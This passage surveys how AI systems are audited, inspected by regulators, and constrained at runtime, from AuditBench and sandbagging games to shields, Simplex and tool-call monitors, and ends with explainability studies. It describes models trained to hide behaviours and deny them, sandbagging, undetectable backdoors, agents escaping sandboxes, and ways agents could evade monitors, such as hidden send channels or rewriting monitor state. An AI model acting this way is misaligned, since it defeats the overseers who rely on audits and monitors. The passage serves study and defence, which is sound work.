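Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues repeated the idea on a larger scale in *AuditBench* (2026). They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country, and trained the models not to confess. Half of the models learned their behaviour from examples of it, and the other half from documents describing it. An AI agent acted as the auditor and investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and one correct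 guess counted as success.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| The same, plus raw text for the model to continue, written in many versions by a second AI model | 58.0% |
| The same, plus changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed only black-box access. On average, white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for the easiest group of models, but made little or no difference for those that had learned from examples. The two studies measured different things, which is why this result seems to contradict the Anthropic game. In the game, Marks and colleagues' human experts could follow a lead for days and had the training data, which the agent lacked. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often failed to benefit from good tools. Sometimes it barely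 used a tool, could not pick out the useful part of the tool's output, or saw the right evidence but failed to draw the conclusion.

The difficulty of an audit depends heavily on what there is to find. In ordinary conversation, the agent discovered an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. With its best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time when models had learned from documents. The tool's advantage largely disappeared when models had learned from examples and then undergone the stronger training against confessing.

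These figures help estimate how much a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden fault. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and an auditor finds 58 per cent of such faults and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are faulty, and 42 of those pass along with the 900 sound ones. A model that passes therefore has about a 4.5 per cent chance of being faulty, down from 10 per cent before the audit. That reduction is useful, but far from an assurance that the model is sound. Real auditors also raise false alarms, and AuditBench does not measure how often, because every model in it has something to find.

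*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether an outside team could distinguish models that did worse on tests than they could have from models that did not. The team did not know how the models had been trained, and the rules did not allow it to compare one model with another, since a real auditor would usually have only one to examine. It could not reliably tell the two groups apart. A game like this cannot give a detection rate for real systems, because the outcome depends on how well one team hid the underperformance and how well another looked for it.

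Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under common cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of model can in theory plant faults that no feasible inspection of the weights will reveal.

### What the law lets inspectors see

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies build into many products. The office can do so if the documents a provider has supplied are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate serious risks at European level, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. It may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming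 interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

That wording allows much more than black-box tests. It does not mention weights or training data, so how deep an inspection can go may depend on what counts as "appropriate" in each case. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. If a provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 does not require an inspection before a model goes on sale, and most models may never be inspected.

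Illinois has chosen regular audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to MINT Research, it requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, starting on 1 January 2028. A compliance audit checks whether a company has met its obligations. If those obligations are weak, a dangerous model can pass, just as a faulty program can meet a poor specification.

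California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers have to publish their safety plans and report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. The Act as passed does not require them to hire any. A reader can therefore find out that no outside evaluator examined a model, but has no right to demand an examination.

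The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which endorsed the Illinois bill, has proposed four levels of assurance so that readers can tell a shallow audit from a deep one. Casper and colleagues similarly argued in 2024 that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had. A one-page summary could read "no serious problems found" after either a week of queries or months with the weights and training data.

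### Evaluators inside the laboratories

By the autumn of 2026, the deepest access for outsiders came from voluntary promises. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work within a company and see much of what its employees see. Later that month, six companies, including these two, signed a White House accord that is not legally binding, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

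Earlier outside reviewers depended more on what a company chose to show them. In 2025, the non-profit METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models. METR used public information, and Anthropic also gave it some unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A reviewer in this position can test the company's argument, but may not know which other documents to ask for.

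Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had begun working with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. They have company computers, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic's staff can speak to them much as they would to colleagues, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions include customer data, confidential legal advice and details of the models' architecture. The architecture exception could matter for safety because a change in architecture can move reasoning out of the text that people can read, which was one reason for concern about OpenAI's Astra.

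METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. Infobae describes three tiers, and organisations on the lowest, such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, need Anthropic's permission to publish their findings.

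These terms resulted from a dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic denied that this account described all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. The conflict over trade secrets has no easy solution, because the details of how a company trains its models can be both its most valuable secrets and the best evidence of risk.

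Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are another concern. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in those companies. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic also pays for Accenture's work. Accenture may still do the work honestly, but it could lose more money over a critical report than METR would. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine.

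OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators receive access to resources such as unreleased models, source code and training data. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. An employee can come across a problem that nobody was looking for, whereas evaluators with access limited to one assessment need to know in advance where to look.

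Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will check four claims:

- Training did not reward models for *subversion*, which means covertly working against their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its two reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

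The claim about strong tests has the weakness of all sampling, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The claim about internal use is easier to check because it concerns work that models have already done, so Apollo does not have to assume that use resembles testing. But Apollo can examine only what OpenAI's monitoring systems recorded, and it will find any damage only after a model has done it.

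## Enforcing limits while the system runs

If engineers cannot verify a system in advance and their tests leave doubt, they can still limit what the system does while it runs. They can do this with a *runtime monitor*, a component that checks each proposed action and can block or replace it.

A monitor needs much less than full inspection. To show that the delivery robot never drives forward when its sensor reads "obstacle", an inspector has to account for every run the robot could produce. A monitor deals only with the run in progress, one action at a time. It compares each command with the sensor reading and changes "forward" to "stop" when the reading is "obstacle". If P is this requirement, R is any robot at all, and R′ is the same robot behind the monitor, then

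L_R′ ⊆ L_P

The engineer proves this once, for the monitor's few lines of code, and the proof holds whether R follows readable rules or a network that nobody understands. The robot version of Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this proof, because she doesn't need to determine what R would do without the monitor.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which requirements a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a system's steps and halt the system before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has no information about what the system will do next or what it would have done with other inputs, so it cannot enforce a requirement that compares runs. Schneider's example is secrecy, since whether an outsider can infer a secret from a program's output depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different.

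The monitor also has to halt a run as soon as the steps so far are unacceptable, because the system might stop there, even if later steps could have corrected the problem. Every violation has to show up after finitely many steps, or there would be no point at which the monitor could halt the run.

The requirements that pass these tests are *safety properties*, which state that nothing bad ever happens. A requirement that something good eventually happens does not pass. Schneider gives the example of a seller whom a customer has paid. A monitor can block everything the seller might do except provide the service, but it cannot make him provide it, because a seller who stops has taken no forbidden step. Similarly, a monitor can keep the delivery robot from driving anywhere except to the customer's door, but it cannot make the robot set off.

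A monitor cannot enforce a deadline by halting the program, because the clock keeps running. This is true even though a requirement such as "the customer gets an answer within ten minutes" is a safety property, since a late answer is a definite bad event. Schneider notes that a monitor could enforce a limit counted in the program's own steps.

Monitors that can hold actions back and release them later can enforce somewhat more. For example, a payment system could keep a customer's money on hold until the robot confirms the delivery. No completed run would then include a payment for a parcel that wasn't delivered, although the customer might still wait forever for the parcel.

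Several monitors watching the same system together enforce all their rules, so engineers can write and check each rule separately. However, a monitor can be too strict to be useful. One that halts a delivery robot as soon as someone switches it on enforces every rule about what the robot must not do, but it also stops the robot from delivering any parcels.

### A simple backup behind a complex controller

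Halting a program takes an instant, but a moving robot needs time and space to stop, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. A monitor for such a machine has to act early and have something safe to switch to. Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described a design for this, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It pairs a complex controller that nobody has verified with a simple backup that somebody has. In every control cycle, the design works as follows:

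1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A switching rule works out the worst situation the machine could be in at the end of the cycle if it carries out the command.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from there, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise the backup takes control.

The engineers prove that the backup can keep the machine safe if it takes over in any situation within a certain set, and that the switching rule never lets the machine leave this set. As with a loop invariant, the machine starts inside the set and every cycle keeps it there. The complex controller doesn't appear in the proof, so it can be a neural network of any size. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one that uses the well-tested control laws of the older 747.

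Suppose a neural network drives the delivery robot towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and the backup does nothing but brake, at 2 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

v²/(2b) = 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre.

The switching rule runs every tenth of a second, and the robot covers 20 centimetres in that time. The distance sensor may be wrong by up to 10 centimetres. The rule therefore subtracts 30 centimetres from the reading and lets the network drive on only if at least 1 metre remains. If the robot starts 3 metres from the wall and the sensor happens to be accurate, the last few decisions are these:

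| Time | Sensor reading | Distance left after another cycle, at worst | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 1.8 m | 1.5 m | Network |
| 0.7 s | 1.6 m | 1.3 m | Network |
| 0.8 s | 1.4 m | 1.1 m | Network |
| 0.9 s | 1.2 m | 0.9 m | Backup |

The backup takes over after 0.9 seconds, and the robot stops 20 centimetres from the wall one second later. It would stop there even if the network were commanding it to drive into the wall. A monitor that waited until the robot was about to touch the wall would act too late, because the robot needs a metre to stop.

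The calculation assumes full braking power, an accurate sensor and a stationary wall. On a wet floor that halves the braking power, the robot needs 2 metres to stop. The backup still takes over 1.2 metres from the wall, so the robot hits it at about 1.3 metres per second, even though every component has done what the engineers proved it would. Even on a dry floor, a person walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second shortens the gap by another metre while it brakes.

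The glass door remains a problem if the switching rule gets its distances from the camera network, whose output shows free space there. The backup can cover the network's mistakes only if it has its own sensor, such as an ultrasonic one, which detects glass.

### Shielding a machine while it learns

In *reinforcement learning*, a machine tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually comes to prefer actions that earn more. Without protection, it learns not to hit walls by hitting them. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, show how to compute a monitor that prevents this from the first trial onwards. They call it a *shield*, and they build it before the learning starts:

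1. An engineer writes the safety specification in temporal logic, along with a coarse model of how the surroundings can behave.
2. A program combines the two into a game. In each turn, the surroundings do anything the model allows, and the machine responds with an action. The machine loses if it ever violates the specification.
3. The program crosses out the states in which the machine has lost. It then crosses out every state from which the surroundings can force the machine into one of these, and repeats this until it finds no more.
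4. In each remaining state, the shield permits exactly those actions that cannot lead to a crossed-out state.

The third step makes the shield check for future danger. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, while nothing has visibly gone wrong.

Alshiekh and colleagues' main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The learning program looks for the filling pattern that uses the least energy, which nobody knows beforehand.

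The game for this tank has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, enough to fill the tank from 94 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

Engineers can place a shield before or after the learning program. A shield placed before it gives the program a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield placed after it replaces only the program's unsafe choices, so it also works on a finished controller that no longer learns. If the program ranks its preferred actions, the shield can pick the highest-ranked safe one. This second kind of shield has to stay on after training, because the program may never learn to avoid unsafe actions that the shield has always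 corrected.

The computation needed to build a shield depends on the specification and the coarse model, and hardly at all on the learning program, which makes shields attractive for controllers that nobody can read. A shield also interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if the modelled environment could then force the system to violate the specification.

The shield's guarantee lasts only until the surroundings do something that the model excludes, because the machine then automatically wins the game. The mathematics requires this rule. If a faulty pump delivered 3 litres per second instead of 2, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow.

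A more cautious model gives better protection but leaves more of the machine's abilities unused. If the delivery robot's engineers assumed a wet floor everywhere, its backup would have to brake a metre earlier even in dry corridors. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) addresses this with shields that start strict and permit more as the machine gathers evidence about its surroundings. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) covers probabilistic models, where a shield limits the chance of harm instead of ruling it out.

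### Whether ethical governors are impossible

In 2009, Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech proposed an *ethical governor*, a monitor that would stop an armed robot from using force unlawfully. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude from their theorems that ethical governors cannot exist.

Their own proofs include an example of why this does not follow. No algorithm can decide for every late-start robot whether it will ever drive into obstacles. But an engineer who passes such a robot's commands through the obstacle monitor doesn't need to know, because the monitor blocks the first forbidden command whenever it comes. The robot in their second theorem makes the verifier's verdict false, but it cannot do this to a monitor, because a monitor gives no verdict on the robot as a whole and keeps checking for as long as the robot runs.

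The conclusion is closer to the truth for ethics in general than for obstacles. Moral and legal rules include duties to act, such as helping someone who has fallen, and a monitor that can only halt the robot cannot enforce them. They also require treating people alike, which can only be checked by comparing runs. And a monitor can only apply conditions that somebody has written in terms of what it can detect, such as "drives forward while the sensor reads 'obstacle'" but not "humiliates a patient". Even halting can be wrong, as when a robot stops in front of a fire exit. These limits are serious, but they come from Schneider's result and the difficulty of writing specifications, so a governor for a narrow set of clear prohibitions remains possible.

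### An ethical layer with a verified core

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), built an ethical layer that can start an action to protect someone as well as prohibit actions. They tested it on two small humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres that contained one "safe" and one "dangerous" object. One robot stood in for a human, and the other had the ethical layer. The layer's code of ethics was Asimov's laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. They chose these laws for being simple and well known, and did not recommend them for real robots.

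About once a second, the layer goes through these steps:

1. The robot's ordinary controller suggests places to walk to.
2. A simulation predicts how close the human and the robot would come to danger in each case. It assumes that the human is walking in a straight line towards an object and does not know which objects are dangerous.
3. If every option leaves the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points at which the robot could step into the human's path.
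4. A decision module compares the options by the laws, in order of priority, and picks the best.

In one trial, the "human" ordered the robot to walk to the dangerous object and then set off towards it as well. The robot ignored the order and cut the human off. Once the human had stopped, it went to the object as instructed.

Bremner and colleagues verified the decision module with AJPF, the model checker that Dennis, Fisher and others had already used for pilotless aircraft and convoys. AJPF tried every possible result of comparing the options. With two options, there were 1,192 states and checking each law took less than a minute, but with three, the search had not finished after a week.

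They then assumed that the comparisons are consistent, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is also better than C. This cut the search to about 1.7 million states and roughly three days for each law. Under the same assumption, they proved that the module eventually chooses an option. Without it, the checker had found cases in which three options beat one another in a circle and the module chose none. In the rescue trials, however, the robot had five options to compare, two more than the largest search covered.

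The proofs therefore show that the module makes the choice the laws require, given the simulation's predictions and at most three options. They do not show that the predictions are right, that the planner has found a good option, or that the robot will arrive in time. In some trials the predicted walking times were wrong, and the robot met the human from the side instead of head-on. The rescues still worked, helped by frequent replanning and speeds of only 2 and 4 centimetres per second. As in the earlier work with AJPF, Bremner and colleagues aim to show that the robot acts "for the right reasons", not that it always does the right thing.

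They also point to a method that would make the gap less dangerous. A second monitor checks the assumptions behind a proof and raises an alarm when the surroundings violate them. The alarm alerts the system or its overseers that the proof no longer applies, but it does not repair the proof.

### Rules for agents that use tools

Nobody can verify the language model inside an agent, but a monitor can check each tool call before the agent's software carries it out.

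One of Schneider's examples from 2000 applies to today's agents. His monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first, moves to the second when the program reads a file, and then blocks every attempt to send a message. An agent under this rule could not read a customer's records and then mail them to a stranger, even if it found instructions to do so on a malicious web page.

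The rule works only if "send" includes every way of sending. Schneider warns that a system may have many, some obvious and others buried deep inside it. For example, an agent could put the records into the address of a web page it requests. The monitor must also be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can write to the monitor's memory can change "file read" back to "no file read".

The rules may contain mistakes, especially if another AI model wrote them, but they are short and precise enough for engineers to verify in full. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a tool for verifying rules written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), which many systems use to decide whether to allow a request. The tool passes each question about the rules to Z3, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of logical conditions or shows that none exist.

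Suppose a rule allows requests through ports 80 and 443, the usual channels for web traffic, but only in production, meaning on the live system. An AI agent rewrites it in a shorter form:

```
Original:   (is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)
Rewritten:  is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

CEL applies `&&` ("and") before `||` ("or"), so the condition about production in the rewritten rule covers only port 80. The tool reports a violation and gives a counterexample, a request through port 443 outside production. Testing the new rule only on the live system would never reveal the difference. Once the brackets are in the right place, the tool confirms that the two rules always give the same result.

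In a second example, an engineer assumes that every request uses either a port up to 80 or one above 1024, and the tool returns port 81 as a counterexample. The tool can also check a whole policy against a requirement. In Google's example, the policy must refuse every request that has no approval and does not come from an administrator. The tool finds that one line of the policy lets programs with special privileges into production without checking for either.

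Google's claim of "mathematical certainty across the infinite spectrum of inputs" needs three qualifications. The tool reports "Inconclusive" if a possible problem depends on a function it has no description of. It examines nested data, such as lists inside lists, only to a depth that the user sets. The proof also doesn't establish whether the inputs are accurate, so if another program wrongly labels a test machine as production, the verified rule will let the request through.

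*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses a solver to check whether agents' tool calls comply with a policy. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets developers specify which event triggers a check, what to check, and how to respond, for instance by asking the user. Its rules prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe actions by agents that execute code, and all hazardous actions by agents that control simulated robots. When a language model wrote the rules for the simulated robots, they caught only about 71 per cent of the risky cases. The enforcement worked the same way in both tests, so the difference came from the quality of the rules.

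*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a defense against instructions hidden in web pages and emails. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a small program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material but cannot call any tools. The software that executes the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks this against a policy before every tool call. An email can therefore supply the text of a summary but cannot add a step that sends the summary to an attacker.

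CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard set of tests, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without its protection. CaMeL does not guarantee that what the agent reads is true, so an email containing false claims can still lead to a false summary.

In several incidents in 2026, language-model agents escaped environments that their developers believed were isolated, and some of them broke into other organisations' systems. A limit on an agent works only while the assumptions about its surroundings are true, including the assumption that the agent has no other way out.

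### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting verified limits around much more capable systems by combining three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Where certainty is out of reach, the proof can instead set an upper limit on the probability of harm. The water tank shield is a small version of this idea, with flow rates as its world model.

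Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), doubts that this can work for the dangers people fear most. He argues that proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the approximation behind it. Proving that an AI system will not help create a deadly virus would require a model of how molecules affect the human body, and no existing model is nearly good enough. Even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to predict what would happen. Dickson also expected that AI would not improve such models much until it was too late. He adds that anyone who relies on a proof about a machine has to keep checking that the machine in the building is still the one the proof describes.

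Dalrymple and colleagues partly address this by accepting a model that allows a range of outcomes rather than requiring an exact model. The tank model, for example, puts the outflow anywhere between 0 and 1 litre per second. The proof holds as long as the real outcome stays within the range. This works well for water and brakes, where engineers know the range. For a new molecule in a human body, a range wide enough to be trustworthy would probably include both "harmless" and "deadly", so the verifier would have to reject almost everything.

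Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a narrower specification. For example, they could prove that a machine for making DNA never starts an order without a valid approval, which requires no model of the body. They would then rely on the people who approve orders to reject harmful ones.

Dickson's point about AI assistance looks weaker than it did in 2024. AI agents proved the security properties of Signal's code in four weeks, work that would once have taken specialists years. But those proofs depend on an exact description of a processor that people designed. We have no comparable description of a human body or a society, so faster proofs do not resolve his main objection.

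*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which an international group of researchers published in May 2025, divides AI safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release. It recommends defence in depth, in which several imperfect safeguards each catch some failures that the others miss. On this view, a proof can strengthen one safeguard without replacing the others.

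The most direct attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would use world models and proofs to check what other AI systems do in fields such as energy networks. In late 2025, ARIA shifted the programme's focus from training specialised AI for this purpose to the mathematical tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs, because general AI models were improving so quickly. Energy networks are a fairer test than viruses because engineers already have good models of how electricity flows, though they would still have to predict how people will use it.

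## Whether inspectable systems are understood by the people who rely on them

A proof that the delivery robot never drives forward while its sensor reads "obstacle" does not explain to a customer why the robot turned left just before it reached her door. The proof would hold whether the robot turned left, turned right or stood still. After the robot hits the glass door, an engineer can explain exactly why: the sensor read "clear", and the program drives forward on that reading. But that explanation does not assure anyone that the robot will avoid the next door. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, call users' need for a useful mental model of a robot "orthogonal" to verification, because work on one does not automatically help with the other.

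### A complete table and an explanation

Suppose the robot calls for help whenever its battery is at the lowest of its four levels, and whenever it is delivering and its sensor reads "obstacle". An engineer could print its behaviour as a table with 384 rows, one for each state. The entry would be "call for help" in 144 of them. Because the table covers every state, an inspector can check any requirement about single decisions against it.

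A customer standing next to the robot would learn very little from the table. To find the right row, she would need to know the robot's mode, position, battery level and sensor reading. She would then read that the robot calls for help in this state, which she can already see. The rule is more useful because it covers all 144 rows in one sentence and includes only the facts that matter. Engineers can produce such explanations automatically in several ways.

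### Answers from the robot's own records

Belief-desire-intention agents, the programs that Fisher, Dennis and Webster verified, store the reasons for their choices in a readable form. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, use this to answer users' questions. Their software records the main events as the agent runs. If the delivery robot worked this way, its record might include these lines:

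1. The battery sensor reports the lowest level.
2. The agent adds the belief that its battery is low.
3. This belief triggers the plan "get help", and the plan's condition, that nobody is already on the way, holds.
4. The agent selects the plan and carries out its first step, a call to the staff.

If the customer asks why the robot called, the software works backwards from line 4. It finds the plan that contained the call, then the belief that led the agent to select that plan, and normally stops there. She can click on the belief to see its source, the sensor report. For each robot, the developers write a dictionary that translates the program's terms into ordinary phrases.

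The tool's answers are reliable about what the program did because they draw on a record of its steps, but the beliefs in that record may be false. Koeman and colleagues showed sample answers to the developers of a program that guides a pilotless aircraft around oil rigs, and the developers considered them useful for its operators. The operators had not yet tried the tool, which also could not explain why an agent had *not* done something.

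*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a way to answer some of those questions. Its example is a rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. An inspector asks why the rover can't go to a certain point. The software has the agent try out the instruction without moving, finds the rule that blocks it, and reports that the point is too close to a storage drum. The model checker AJPF can search the same agent's program, so one program could provide both the proof and the explanation. Luckcuck and colleagues had designed this system but not yet built it. Trying out one instruction covers only one situation, so it would help the inspector understand the safety rule but could not replace the search.

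### Summaries of a whole policy

Many controllers have no beliefs or plans to record. Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah of MIT presented a method for explaining such controllers in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (2017). Developers first write true-or-false statements that people understand, such as "the battery is at its lowest level", and code to check each one. The software then observes the controller at work and builds a model of its *policy*, which is the action it chooses in each state.

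If a user asks when the robot calls for help, the software collects the states in which the robot does so. It then looks for a short combination of the statements that is true in all those states and false in the others. For the delivery robot, this would recover the original rule from the 144 rows, even if the program stored only the table. The software can use the same method to show what the robot does in a given situation and why it did not take a certain action.

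A summary can use only the statements on the list, so it will never mention glass if nobody wrote a statement about glass. It may also be wrong about states the software has not observed. Some policies have no short summary because they follow no pattern that the statements can express.

### The smallest set of facts that fixes a decision

A *formal explanation* comes with a proof. It is a set of facts about the input that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, and from which nobody can remove a fact without losing that guarantee. Suppose the robot is delivering on square 7 with its battery at the lowest level, its sensor reads "obstacle", and it calls for help. A program can release these facts one at a time and check every state that then becomes possible:

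| Fact released | Facts still fixed | States to check | Always calls for help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Delivering, battery lowest, "obstacle" | 16 | Yes, so drop the position |
| Battery | Delivering, "obstacle" | 64 | Yes, so drop the battery |
| Mode | "Obstacle" | 192 | No, so keep the mode |
| Sensor reading | Delivering | 128 | No, so keep the reading |

The explanation is that the robot was in delivery mode and its sensor read "obstacle". If the program instead drops the mode and the sensor reading before the battery, only the low battery remains. That explanation is also correct, and it is the smallest because it needs only one fact.

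A customer who is told only that a trolley is in the robot's way may move the trolley and then wonder why the robot is still calling for help. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that an explanation has to fit both the listener's question and her mental model, which may include false beliefs. For example, a customer who can see the trolley but wrongly thinks the battery is full needs to be told about the battery.

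The method takes one check per fact, which is easy with four facts and 384 states. For a neural network, each check is a verification problem of the kind that Katz and colleagues proved NP-complete, and a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels needs 784 checks. Finding the smallest explanation is harder, and in 2020 Pablo Barceló and his colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even for decision trees, which are among the easiest programs to read. A formal explanation of an image may also consist of hundreds of pixels that together guarantee the answer "obstacle", which an engineer can trust but few users would recognise as a reason.

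### Watching a robot with and without a display

None of these methods shows that people understand the result. Wortham and colleagues tested how well people understood a small robot that searches for humans. The robot chooses between six "drives", including avoiding obstacles, detecting people and sleeping to save its battery. Some observers saw a display that shows the drives as labelled boxes and highlights each one as it becomes active. The researchers asked observers questions such as what the robot was trying to do and why its lights flashed. One researcher, who did not know which observers had seen the display, scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 6.

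| Experiment | People | Average score without display | Average score with display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute video online | 45 | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Live robot in a science centre | 55 | 1.89 | 3.52 |

The improvement is large and appeared in both experiments, although nobody had explained the display to the observers. Wortham and Rogers found a comparable improvement in *The Muttering Robot* when the robot spoke its choices aloud, which is useful where nobody can look at a screen. Developers may also benefit, since Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson note in *Robot transparency* that designers have trouble working out their own robots' behaviour just by watching.

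However, observers who averaged about 3.5 out of 6 still misunderstood a good deal. Some people with science or engineering degrees thought the robot was mapping the room or looking for certain colours, and one wondered whether it was about to throw something into a bucket. Observers also judged their own understanding poorly. Of those who watched the video without the display, 68 per cent said they understood the robot's objective, yet their average score was below 2. This matters for calibrated trust, because people who wrongly believe they understand a machine have no reason to look for an explanation.

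More recently, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, described scenes with a kitchen robot to 33 students and academics to find out when they wanted explanations and which kinds they found useful. In one scene, the user asks the robot to load cups from the table into the dishwasher, and the robot goes to the dishwasher first because it can't open the door while holding the cups. The odds that a participant wanted an explanation more than tripled with each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale. Participants rated explanations that gave the key circumstances at 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 1.6 for those that gave only the robot's overall goal. Long lists of the robot's beliefs scored 3.9, so more information did not always make an explanation more useful.

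Wang and colleagues measured what people preferred after reading a description, not whether they understood the robot better or made better decisions. People can prefer a description that helps with neither. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites one earlier study in which robots' explanations could fail to improve understanding or decisions, and another in which explanations at several levels of detail helped people understand.

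Wang and colleagues also propose that a robot explain itself only when its next action does not usually follow the previous one. This would spare users many unnecessary explanations, but a dangerous action may be what the user expects. The delivery robot drives straight down the corridor towards the glass door, as it does on every other trip, so it would give no explanation before the crash.

### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

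*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at noticing when it is wrong. In four experiments with a total of 3,800 people, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. All participants who were given its predictions saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices. Some also saw the formula itself, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others did not. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

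People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what it would predict, so in that sense they understood it. They did not follow its predictions more closely than people with the eight-fact black box followed theirs, although most would have done better by accepting the prices it predicted.

The formula priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high because it ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model made better estimates than those who had one.

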